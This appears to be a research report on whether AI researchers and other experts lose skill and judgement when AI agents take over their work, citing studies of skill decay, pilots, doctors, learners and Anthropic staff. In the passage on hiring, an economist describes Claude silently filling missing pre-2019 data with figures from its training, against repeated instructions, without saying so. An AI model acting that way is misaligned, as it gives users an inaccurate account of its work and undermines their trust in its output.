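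These figures don't show that people would have done better, because the study did not run the same checks on human-written changes. Two of the researchers inspected a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the reported problems were false alarms. Still, some of the common problems would matter in a training pipeline. The most common was code that catches errors too broadly, sometimes without reporting them, which could silently drop every data file that fails to load. The checkers also found 24,357 unused function arguments. Forgather's fault was similar, but an ordinary checker could easily miss it because the value got lost between templates rather than inside one function.

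Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 807 projects that adopted the coding assistant Cursor. Development sped up only temporarily, while the code became more complex and stayed that way. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports similar accounts from practitioners and links inconsistent designs and maintenance trouble to unclear requirements, missing context and changes that nobody had asked the AI to make. Neither defect counts nor practitioners' accounts directly measure how well developers understand their code.

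Researchers will probably understand less of their code if they rely on reading it. The typical engineer at Anthropic now merges eight times as much code as before. An engineer who used to read every line would now cover only an eighth of that code in the same hours at the same speed. Yet 78.1% of participants in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* reviewed AI-written code by hand, and fewer used automated tests. Reading would probably not have exposed Forgather's fault, since the configuration looked correct. A short test that compared the requested block size with the one in use would have caught it on the first run, and an agent could write such tests for hundreds of settings.

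## How quickly do experienced people lose a skill they no longer use?

Experienced people can lose a substantial part of a skill within months after they stop using it, though the speed varies widely between tasks. Practised movements tend to last longer than the ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose problems, which is mainly what researchers need for a training run. All this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, cockpits, clinics and offices, because nobody has yet measured the loss in AI researchers.

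### How much people forget

Psychologists who study skill decay usually train people on a task, test them, leave them without practice for a while and test them again. To compare results from different tasks, they compute an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how much scores vary between people:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}}{s}$$

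If $d = -1$, the average person performs about as well after the break as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom out of 100 did before it.

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 such results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives their averages for 178 of them:

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average effect size |
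|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Longer breaks generally went with larger losses (a correlation of −0.51), but the averages don't fall steadily. People who had gone one or two weeks without practice seem to have lost more than twice as much as people who had gone one to three months, probably because the rows contain different tasks. Half of the results came from breaks of a week or less, and only three came from breaks of more than a year, for which Tatel elsewhere gives −1.40. The table is good evidence that people lose a lot of skill, but it doesn't reliably show how fast they lose it.

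Arthur and colleagues also found a larger average loss on cognitive tasks (effect size −1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). The loss was larger when tests measured accuracy (−1.02) than when they measured speed (−0.33). If this holds for training runs, a researcher who returns to them after a break might judge a curve almost as quickly as before but be wrong more often. The difference between the accuracy and speed results is hard to interpret, though, because people can trade accuracy for speed.

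Years of tuning may help a veteran keep the skill, but the evidence is mixed. A 1992 meta-analysis found that overlearning, or practice beyond the point of proficiency, had a moderate benefit for retention. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough to tell how much people had overlearned.

Tatel and Phillip Ackerman have since published a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 results from 457 reports. With each month without practice, people lost another 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed. They had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. These are the best available figures for how quickly people lose skills, but they cover only skills that involve movement, such as typing or inserting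 a breathing tube.

Judgement about training runs might fade faster or slower than that. In *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of skills relevant to employers, Wang found more decay in tasks with greater cognitive demands, but only modest decay in complex tasks. Judging a training run is both cognitively demanding and complex. Wang had no results from breaks longer than 180 days.

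### What airline pilots kept and lost

Many people in these studies had only recently learned the task. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) instead tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but automation did much of the work, so they were more like a researcher whose agents do the tuning than someone who has left the field.

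The pilots first flew with all the automation on. They then flew without the autopilot, which moves the controls, and then also without the flight director, which shows the pilot how to move them. In a separate test, they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which follows a planned route by itself. The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, then simulated three failures.

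The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Yet on arrival at the airport without either aid, the group went off course in one of 48 cases and missed their altitude in five. Neither error was significantly more common than with the autopilot on. The pilots had the most trouble with speed after an abandoned landing, when they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director on and two of 32 with it off.

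Navigation was much worse. None of the pilots still practised with beacons alone. Fifteen could tune the radio and 15 could fly to the beacon, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three had descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Casner and colleagues attribute the more serious errors to pilots' failure to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

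The pilots noticed the instrument failures but often did not investigate them. In 47 of 48 cases they said that something was wrong, but only 11 of the 16 pilots compared the faulty altimeter with the working ones in the cockpit, and only nine diagnosed the faulty heading indicator. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

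Reading a training run requires the abilities these pilots did poorly on: knowing where the run is in its schedule, expecting what should come next, and checking one measurement against another. It requires almost no hand-eye skill. A researcher with the same pattern of loss would still say that a loss curve looked odd, but might not compare it with the loss on held-out text or look at the data. The pilots had an advantage, since two of their three faults caused conflicting readings on nearby instruments, while in a silent training failure all the usual curves look normal.

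Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they can't show how well those pilots navigated before they relied on automation. In a 1971 experiment that they describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at cognitive skills such as remembering procedures and keeping track of completed steps.

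Close supervision may slow the loss. During Casner and colleagues' simulator flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, and researchers who follow their agents' runs closely would too. But the study had 16 pilots and no earlier test of their skills, so the inattentive ones may always have been worse at navigating.

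### Doctors with AI help on some days

Judging a curve also involves spotting something odd by eye, and the closest parallel comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. The centres used the system only on some days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

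Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI during about the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

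But the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. If busier doctors looked for less time, they would have found fewer adenomas even with their skill intact. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that other differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after adjustment. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest drops, which could partly be regression to the mean, because a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one.

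In the later period, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI may have only partly made up for the skill the doctors had lost, or changes in workload or patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas, because they still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, only 18% fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI had made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may instead shift their attention from watching every frame to other parts of the examination, which they call skill reallocation. Either change could happen much faster than decay through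 disuse. A researcher who has just begun to rely on agents might likewise look less carefully at the runs that no agent is watching.

Later studies have not found the same drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and a second period without it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first period and 27.2% in the last. Three of them got better and three got worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop seen in Poland may last only while doctors are also using AI.

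*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) counts against that explanation. A Japanese centre had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors may improve over three years for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a real effect in Poland. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The equivalent Polish figure was 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.90, so a modest loss would fit both studies. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small growths, which may be most of what the Polish doctors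 missed, since they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Nature that more studies are needed to confirm the effect (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). For now, the colonoscopy research is a reason to test AI researchers for similar skill loss, but a weak basis for predicting the results.

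### Would researchers notice the loss?

Lenharo also describes a case closer to handing over the tuning completely, since the work was cognitive and people had stopped doing part of it altogether. A group of accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But it is unclear whether they lost the skill in the first six months or the last five years, so the four-month flying experiment is better evidence that cognitive skills can fade within months.

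AI researchers may find it harder than pilots to notice their own decline. A pilot who misses a heading can soon see that the aircraft is off course. A researcher who lets a doubtful run continue may wait weeks for the result, and usually never sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that someone judges 20 doubtful runs a year and is right about 80% of them. Even with no change in skill, the success rates of two such years would typically differ by about

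$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points. A real fall from 80% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Budzyń and colleagues had 1,443 colonoscopies to compare and still could not say whether the drop was nearer 2 points or 10.

Delayed and noisy feedback also makes it less certain how good the original skill was. Some of what a veteran believes about training may rest on chance results from a few runs, and forgetting those beliefs would do no harm. The pilots, by contrast, had learned navigation from procedures that were known to work.

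### Weak intuition and outdated intuition

*Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on precision medicine, describes one family of explanations that treats deskilling as decay through lack of practice. But a researcher's intuition can also become obsolete if training changes, even when the researcher still remembers how it used to work.

The two problems produce different errors. Let $y$ be the right answer to some question about a run, such as the best learning rate, and $\hat{y}$ a researcher's guess. Over many guesses, the average squared error is

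$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}-y)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-y\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})$$

The first term on the right is large when the guesses are wrong in a consistent direction, and the second is large when they are scattered. In the simplest case, decay makes the guesses more scattered, and obsolescence adds a consistent error.

A made-up example shows how someone in constant practice can do worse than someone who is rusty. If we measure errors in guessing the learning rate in doublings, a guess of twice the best value is off by 1. A practised researcher's guesses centre on the best value with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. After a year without tuning, the guesses still centre on the best value, but the standard deviation and the average squared error have both grown to 1. A colleague who kept tuning an older type of model still has a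 standard deviation of 0.5. But the lab has switched to an architecture whose best learning rate is a quarter of the old one, so the colleague's guesses are now two doublings too high on average, and the average squared error is $2^2 + 0.25 = 4.25$. The colleague may also be more confident, since they don't feel they have forgotten anything.

Training methods have changed in ways that could make even an accurate memory of normal runs outdated, as K2-Horizon's late loss spikes showed. Agents could speed this up. Meta's agents kept 325 changes to one model in a month, so an engineer who remembered exactly how it behaved at the start might have been wrong about what was normal by the end. More general knowledge, such as why the loss may barely move early in warmup, should stay useful for longer.

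A lab could find out whether researchers' skill has decayed or is only out of date by testing them on recorded training runs, some from when they still did the tuning and some recent. Researchers whose intuition is only out of date would do badly on the recent runs but still do well on the old ones, while those whose skill has decayed would do worse than before on the old runs too.

Losing an obsolete skill may do very little harm. Pilots need to navigate by beacon mainly when the flight computer is unavailable, and researchers likewise have little need for tuning knowledge that μP has replaced. But the ability to recognise and diagnose a fault is needed most when the automation has gone wrong, so losing it could do more harm.

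### Relearning

People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, although the evidence Tatel cites for this is old and comes from very few people. In the early 1900s the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. He also had two people learn to juggle two balls and tested one of them again after six years. Hill learned to type over five months and returned to it after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these studies people typically could not match their old performance at first, but they regained it in less time than they had originally needed.

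When a test has many trials, people who relearn quickly improve as they go, so their average score overstates how much they had retained. Similarly, a researcher who returns to short fine-tuning runs may see enough of them in a few weeks to recover the skill, but one called in to diagnose a failing month-long pretraining run has to rely on whatever skill remains.

Typing and juggling are also physical skills, and neither task changed while the learners were away. But a researcher who returns to tuning after two years may find a different optimizer, number format and architecture, and would have to learn some of the job for the first time.

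## Do newcomers learn to judge training runs if agents do the work?

Newcomers who hand their work to AI tend to learn less than those who do it themselves. Newcomers who use AI to understand the work may learn about as much as those who work without it. The experiments all concern programming, arithmetic, reading or school mathematics, so they apply to training runs only by analogy. A newcomer's gap in skill could be harder to close than a veteran's, because the newcomer has no earlier skill to relearn.

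### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave an AI assistant to a random half of 52 software developers who were learning a programming library for the first time. The library, Trio, lets a Python program do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and fetching records when some might be missing. The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

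Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. With groups this small, the true gap in quiz scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

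The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to resolve them alone. Debugging is the part of the quiz closest to diagnosing a failed training run, but this result deserves less weight than the overall score because the researchers did not include the comparison in the plan they registered in advance.

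These people were new to the library but not to programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Those who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Similarly, an experienced pretraining researcher who moves to reinforcement learning may have a lot to learn, and could miss it by leaving the first runs to an agent.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

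| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
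| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the average for developers without AI. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked for more explanations. The people who relied on AI for debugging had the lowest scores, perhaps partly because struggling developers asked for more of this help.

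The developers in the first and fourth rows all let the assistant write their code but differed in the questions they asked afterwards. A manager who saw only the finished code could not have told who had learned the library. The developers seem to have had some idea of how much they had learned, since those without AI rated their own learning higher.

People may learn even less with an agent than with a chat assistant. Some developers in the trial spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions and rewording what they wanted to ask, and Shen and Tamkin think this effort may have helped them learn. Nobody has to work out a good question when an agent launches a run, reads the logs and fixes the error. Shen and Tamkin predict a larger loss of learning with agents, but their trial did not include an agent of this kind.

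It may also be hard to get newcomers to work without AI. In an early pilot of the trial, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, as did about 25% in a second pilot with stricter warnings. But these were online workers whom the researchers would never meet, and a junior researcher with a mentor may behave differently.

### Giving up sooner

A newcomer with a puzzling loss curve also has to persist long enough to explain it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief AI help makes people give up sooner. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each.

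In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. It was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Those who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This first comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this with a test that everyone took before any AI was available. The gap then shrank, with the AI group solving 71% against 77%, and the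 difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily have been chance. In the third experiment, on reading questions, the AI group solved 76% against 89% and skipped 8% against 1%. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people did worse once the AI was gone, but less consistent evidence that they gave up more often.

As in the programming trial, results varied with how people had used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. People who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved the most, 89%. They had not scored significantly better than the others on the first test, but they may have been more motivated, so the differences between these groups don't isolate the effect of the AI.

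These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, so the experiments can't show that AI stopped anyone from forming a skill. They also lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas a researcher with an expensive run at stake has good reason to persist. The test came immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that people who see AI solve problems in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than it used to. Marin's team needed weeks to fix its loss spikes. If the explanation is right, a newcomer who had only ever received an agent's diagnosis within minutes might settle for the first plausible cause in a case like that.

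### When AI help does teach

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that lasted longer than a single online session. Nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Some used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning.

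An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had either version. A teacher who looked only at the practice results would have thought that GPT Base was working well. Bastani and colleagues think that students had used this unrestricted version as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm.

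Other studies have found that people learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 participants. People who received help written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. Gains from help written by human tutors were slightly lower than from ChatGPT's in every subject, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of online mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning if the programme forbids it to supply answers.

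Seeing a complete solution doesn't seem to be the problem. ChatGPT's help in the mathematics experiment included worked solutions, and in the fraction experiments even the people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. But they had already tried the problem themselves, while someone who typed "answer?" at the start had no attempt to correct. The comparison groups also differed. AI help looked better than no help but worse than practice that already included feedback on mistakes.

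If this explanation is right, a junior researcher who guesses why a run has slowed down before reading the agent's diagnosis gets useful feedback on the guess. One who reads the diagnosis first may agree with it without learning to make such a diagnosis. This is an inference from studies with different learners, subjects and tests, none of which varied only whether learners attempted a problem before or after seeing the answer.

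### Would full delegation stop producing experts?

In the experiments so far, people did at least some of the work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all of it. The paper is mostly about the limits of AI in natural science. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue that models trained on published papers lack scientists' tacit knowledge, such as the ability to recognise "a curve with the wrong shape".

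They then apply the same point to people. If scientists acquire this knowledge by doing research rather than reading about it, and AI takes over the research, eventually nobody will acquire it. But people would still need it to judge an AI system's surprising results, which they could otherwise only accept on trust. Bisht and colleagues want students to keep running experiments by hand even when a model has already predicted the outcome. They make this argument in an appendix they describe as speculative, and they don't measure how quickly expertise would disappear.

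Their argument is convincing for a lab where newcomers never look at a run. It is weaker for one where newcomers study what the agents do, because agents also produce far more runs to learn from. A junior researcher tuning by hand might see a few runs a week, while Meta's agents completed more than 1,000 in a month. Suppose that a certain fault appears in one run out of 200. The chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ runs is

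$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^n$$

which is about 39% for 100 runs and 99% for 1,000. At five minutes each, looking through 1,000 finished runs would take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. That is less time than a junior might spend babysitting a single month-long run, which may never show the fault at all. Exposure to many runs, with feedback on each, could therefore teach some parts of the skill faster than the old way did.

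Agents also record failures that people used to forget. Karpathy's agent rejected nearly all the changes it tried, and papers would rarely report the rejected ones. Bisht and colleagues describe chemistry research that suggests such records are valuable. Models trained on tens of thousands of published reactions predicted new results poorly, because the reactions were so similar and mostly successful. A few thousand more varied examples, including failures, improved the predictions substantially. People, like these models, probably learn little from another healthy training curve when they have already seen many.

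This advantage disappears if the newcomer doesn't look at the runs. Someone who opens only one in ten of those 1,000 runs is back to a 39% chance of seeing the fault. The advantage also shrinks if the agent repairs a failing run before anyone has seen it fail, as MiniMax's M2.7 is meant to do. There are then more runs but fewer errors for the newcomer to resolve, and Shen and Tamkin think their unaided developers learned to debug by resolving errors.

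Newcomers can also lack feedback on how runs turn out. A person who studied the runs in Karpathy's loop would learn only how small models behave in their first five minutes of training. When an agent stops a run because it looks bad, nobody finds out whether it would have recovered. A junior who studied many such runs could learn to repeat the agent's mistakes about which runs are bad.

Thousands of short runs also can't show newcomers the problems that appear only in the largest ones. Most newcomers didn't see those problems when tuning was done by hand either, because large pretraining runs are so rare. For these runs, juniors probably lose the chance to sit beside someone who has seen one fail more than they lose practice of their own. Collins's laser builders depended on that kind of contact. Juniors can have it without doing the tuning themselves, but only if the lab employs both them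 and the experienced person.

### Hiring people who already have intuition

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's report on the interview, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, explains that senior researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of this work.

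The headline is stronger than Clark's quoted words. In June 2026 he gave a milder account on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, according to The Transcript Desk (*Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He described a "barbell" pattern, in which Anthropic hires more senior people than before but also people early in their careers who are used to working with AI. He said some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people. He gave no numbers, and he was describing the company in general, not the people who train its models.

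On the same podcast, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave an example of why experience matters. He had asked Claude to download official statistics and compare American states before and after the pandemic. Claude could not get the data from before 2019 and did not say so. It filled the gap with figures from its training, although he had told it several times not to do this. McCrory said a person might miss this without the tacit knowledge to ask whether the analysis passed "the smell test". Anthropic has therefore changed how it assesses economists. It used to have applicants do the data work themselves, and it now looks more at whether they can direct a model and judge its output. Applicants need to have developed that judgement elsewhere, quite possibly by doing the kind of data work that Claude now does.

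It isn't clear how far junior hiring has fallen elsewhere. McCrory's team found that young people had somewhat more trouble finding jobs in occupations where Claude automates many tasks. But the same occupations had a hiring boom in 2021, which could explain a later slump. McCrory also mentioned a recent paper that suggests remote work is the cause instead.

If many labs preferred to hire experienced people, they would eventually run short of them. A single lab can hire veterans from its competitors, but that doesn't increase the total number. Training a newcomer takes time and money, and another lab can hire that person once they are skilled, so each lab has a reason to leave the training to others.

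A simple model shows how slowly the shortage would appear. Let $h$ be the number of newcomers that all labs together hire each year, $p$ the share of them who develop good intuition, and $q$ the share of experienced researchers who leave the field each year. In the long run, the number of experienced researchers settles at

$$N = \frac{h\,p}{q}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs hire 200 newcomers a year, half of them develop good intuition after five years, and a tenth of the researchers who have it leave each year. The field then has a steady 1,000 researchers with good intuition. If labs cut junior hiring to 160 a year, and only 35% of those newcomers develop good intuition because agents do most of the tuning, the total stays at 1,000 for the first five years, because people who started under the old system are still coming through. It falls to about 820 ten years after the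 change and eventually to 560.

Labs might respond before then. As experienced people became scarcer and more expensive, labs would have more reason to train their own, and newcomers to seek out practice. But in this example, anyone hired in response would still need five years to become experienced. The shortage would do less harm if agents could judge training runs themselves by then.

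## What signs are there that AI researchers are losing this judgement?

Some engineers and researchers at Anthropic say that their skills are fading. Their remarks show how people at one AI company see their own work, most of which is programming. In a randomised trial, trained data analysts usually let an agent settle their judgement calls, but this applies to training runs only by analogy. No known study has tested whether AI researchers have become worse at telling a failing run from a healthy one.

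### What Anthropic's staff say they are losing

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* contains the fullest testimony. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Debugging was the most common use of Claude, and 55% debugged with it every day.

Some of them worried about losing the knowledge people pick up incidentally while solving a problem by hand. One explained that someone who debugs a hard issue alone reads a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help with that issue, but "you're building a model of how the system works". This happens much less when Claude goes straight to the bug. Another used to explore every configuration option of a new tool, but now relies on AI to explain new tools and so feels less expert.

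*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a case where an agent did this kind of searching in place of an engineer. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one environment setting at a time and found the obscure debugging flag responsible in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days. The engineer presumably learned much less about those settings than they would have by searching for days themselves.

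The 2025 study describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much. Bainbridge had made much the same point about plant operators. One employee worried less about being unable to work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. As an example of supervision, a security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

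Staff also turn to each other less. One said 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues ask fewer questions, but said they get better answers and learn faster. Better answers may not fully replace the kind of contact that Collins's laser builders relied on. However, about half the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together.

### Staff who are not worried

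Other employees were not very worried. One said that AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Another said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but thought the skills could come back if they were ever needed. A third said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. One rejected the "getting rusty" framing because it assumes that coding will someday go back to the way it was before Claude 3.5 came out in 2024.

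This last argument is convincing for work that people will never do by hand again. But it doesn't resolve the paradox of supervision, because researchers need to be able to judge runs for as long as they are responsible for approving them. The argument would hold only if agents could take over the supervision too.

### How much the testimony can show

Remarks like these can show which kinds of practice have disappeared, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people have lost a skill, or how much of it. Anthropic says only that "some" staff were worried. It got 68 of the 132 responses by posting in company chat channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly. It then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. People with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to answer.

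The responses were also not anonymous, so staff may have praised Claude more than they would have in private. That makes their worries somewhat more believable, since they don't make the company's product look good, but many colleagues at Anthropic would approve of concern about supervising AI safely.

Very little of the study concerns training runs. The closest figure is that new features accounted for 54.6% of the company's pretraining team's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and much of this was running extra experiments. The team had therefore begun to hand some experiments to the agent by August 2025, but the figure can't show whether its members had become worse at reading the results.

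People may also be poor judges of their own decline, even if they understand AI well. An essay in The Transmitter describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how well they had done.

By June 2026, one employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another said that they feel nothing they do matters on days when everything works, but that when everything breaks, they don't understand why and realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

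This remark sounds the most like lost judgement, but there are other explanations. The employee may still be good at diagnosing faults but not have followed what the agents were doing, or may be responsible for more work than anyone could follow. Someone who had lost the skill would also struggle with a run they had watched closely from the start.

### Fewer corrections

The June article also has some evidence that isn't self-reported. The rate at which Anthropic's staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over partway through a task had fallen steadily for a year, even on the most complex and open-ended work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude writes code that works. That is probably most of the explanation, since Claude also improved on tests with fixed answers.

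But the rate would also fall if people noticed fewer mistakes. Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 30 out of 100 sessions, and staff notice and correct 80% of these mistakes, or 24. A year later, they correct only 12. The table shows two ways this could happen, using invented numbers.

| | Mistakes | Share noticed | Corrections | Mistakes nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 |
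| Second year, if Claude improved a lot | 15 | 80% | 12 | 3 |
| Second year, if Claude improved less and staff noticed less | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |

To tell these apart, a lab needs a count of mistakes that doesn't depend on the same people noticing them. When Anthropic checked some of its past work this way, it found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. Its engineers had missed those bugs, but this doesn't show whether they miss more now than they used to.

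### Experts who let the agent decide

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether the cooperative should extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end the programme.

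They had to make four analytical decisions along the way, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure success by crop yield per hectare, or by yield relative to operating costs
- compare the farms' results directly after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much the results changed over time
- assess the programme for the cooperative's full membership, or only for the farms enrolled in it
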